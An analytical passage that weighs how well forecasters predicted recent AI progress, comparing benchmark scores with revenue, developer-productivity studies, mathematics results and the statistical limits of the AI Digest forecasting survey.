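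Whether AI has met a forecast about ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, also depends on the question's wording. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a LEAP question about when AI would beat superforecasters on the test. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with them. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this means the two were statistically indistinguishable. That result would satisfy a question about matching skilled forecasters if its criteria accepted "no significant difference", but not a question about beating them.

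### Do benchmark gains overstate usefulness?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as sceptics expect. In the Metaculus tournament, benchmark scores beat expectations while most other measures fell short, which fits this view. A plausible explanation is that benchmarks have limited construct validity. For example, the tasks in RE-Bench have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves huge codebases and many jobs at once.

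Programming provided the clearest evidence. OpenAI had already reported 72% on SWE-bench Verified when METR ran a randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools with open-source developers, but the developers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. A comment by GPT-5.4 Pro on AI Futures Project's review also cites a METR finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

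This disagreement is hard to settle with more benchmark results. Someone who expects human-level AI in the 2040s may predict the same scores as someone who expects it in 2030, but think the scores mean less. Epoch AI gives Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for much longer timelines, as an example. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The small difference could easily be chance, so their accuracy doesn't show which group is right about usefulness.

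#### Revenue and adoption

Revenue is the best evidence against Patel's claim. Forecasters who were more optimistic than most of the public still predicted only about half of the three companies' actual revenue for 2025. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the figure of $18 billion in *AI 2027*. Stanford HAI reports that about 53% of people were using generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster rise than for personal computers or the internet. It estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in value beyond what they pay.

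*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch's benchmark index, or roughly 17% per point. But both have risen nearly every year, so they would look related even if their causes were unrelated. Revenue also depends on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

Whether revenue has been surprisingly high also depends on the forecast. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, shows that revenue lagged the roughly $100 billion he had sketched. His clearest miss on the scorecard was the prediction that open-source models would fade, which is a reason not to be very confident of a No on the question about GPT-6.2 Astra.

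#### Research results

Newer studies of programmers are more favourable to AI. The same update cites a later METR study in which AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Employees may overestimate how much their own company's product helps them, but that bias would need to have grown quickly to explain the whole increase.

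Mathematics offers stronger evidence because experts can check the work. Scores on FrontierMath rose sharply during 2025. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that AI had solved a problem that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed in 2019 and failed to solve. Brian planned to write up the solution for publication. That June, the non-profit First Proof gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems. At least one system solved seven of them, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests AI on unpublished mathematics problems*. Paid experts graded the answers, and only publicly available models could take part, according to Scientific American.

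In mathematics, rising benchmark scores were an early sign of research ability. They may be less informative in other fields, because a mathematical problem is well defined whether it appears in a benchmark or a journal, whereas most jobs involve vague instructions, colleagues and changing priorities. Hong's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work also suggest this.

### What the samples allow

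The AI Digest survey had 421 forecasters but only five benchmarks, all covering the same year. Adding forecasters makes the median more stable but doesn't reduce the effect of a surprise they all share, such as o3. Four of the five results were higher than the median forecast. If the results were independent and each was equally likely to be above or below the median, at least four would be above it 19% of the time. The survey therefore doesn't show that its participants tend to underestimate benchmark results.

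The participants also chose to take part, and most came from AI Digest's audience, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well economists, civil servants or the general public would have done. It does not show that they are better forecasters than the superforecasters of 2022, who had to forecast further ahead and had never seen GPT-4.

Individual rankings are even weaker evidence. Cotra came third despite overestimating nearly every benchmark and greatly underestimating revenue. The AI Futures Project reports that three of its staff members finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. That is a good result for a small group, but luck affects who comes near the top because there were only about a dozen questions, and they were related. Lifland, who decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard to limit the conflict of interest.

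In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were too slow as well, which makes the conclusion more credible. But as with any review of forecasts, another reviewer might have chosen different predictions to include.

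In early reviews of accuracy, unresolved questions can also make forecasters look more pessimistic than they were, because questions about when AI will reach a milestone resolve early if progress is fast but stay open if it is slow. Some questions remain unresolved for other reasons. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), about MMLU, closed in June 2025 and was still unresolved months later. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, and the shortage will ease only slowly if leading benchmarks keep saturating within two years of release.

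Forecasters should allow for large errors in both directions rather than add points to every prediction, which would have helped on Cybench but increased the error on SWE-bench Verified. On the four percentage-based benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points after about a year, while the question about GPT-6.2 Astra has a margin of 5.
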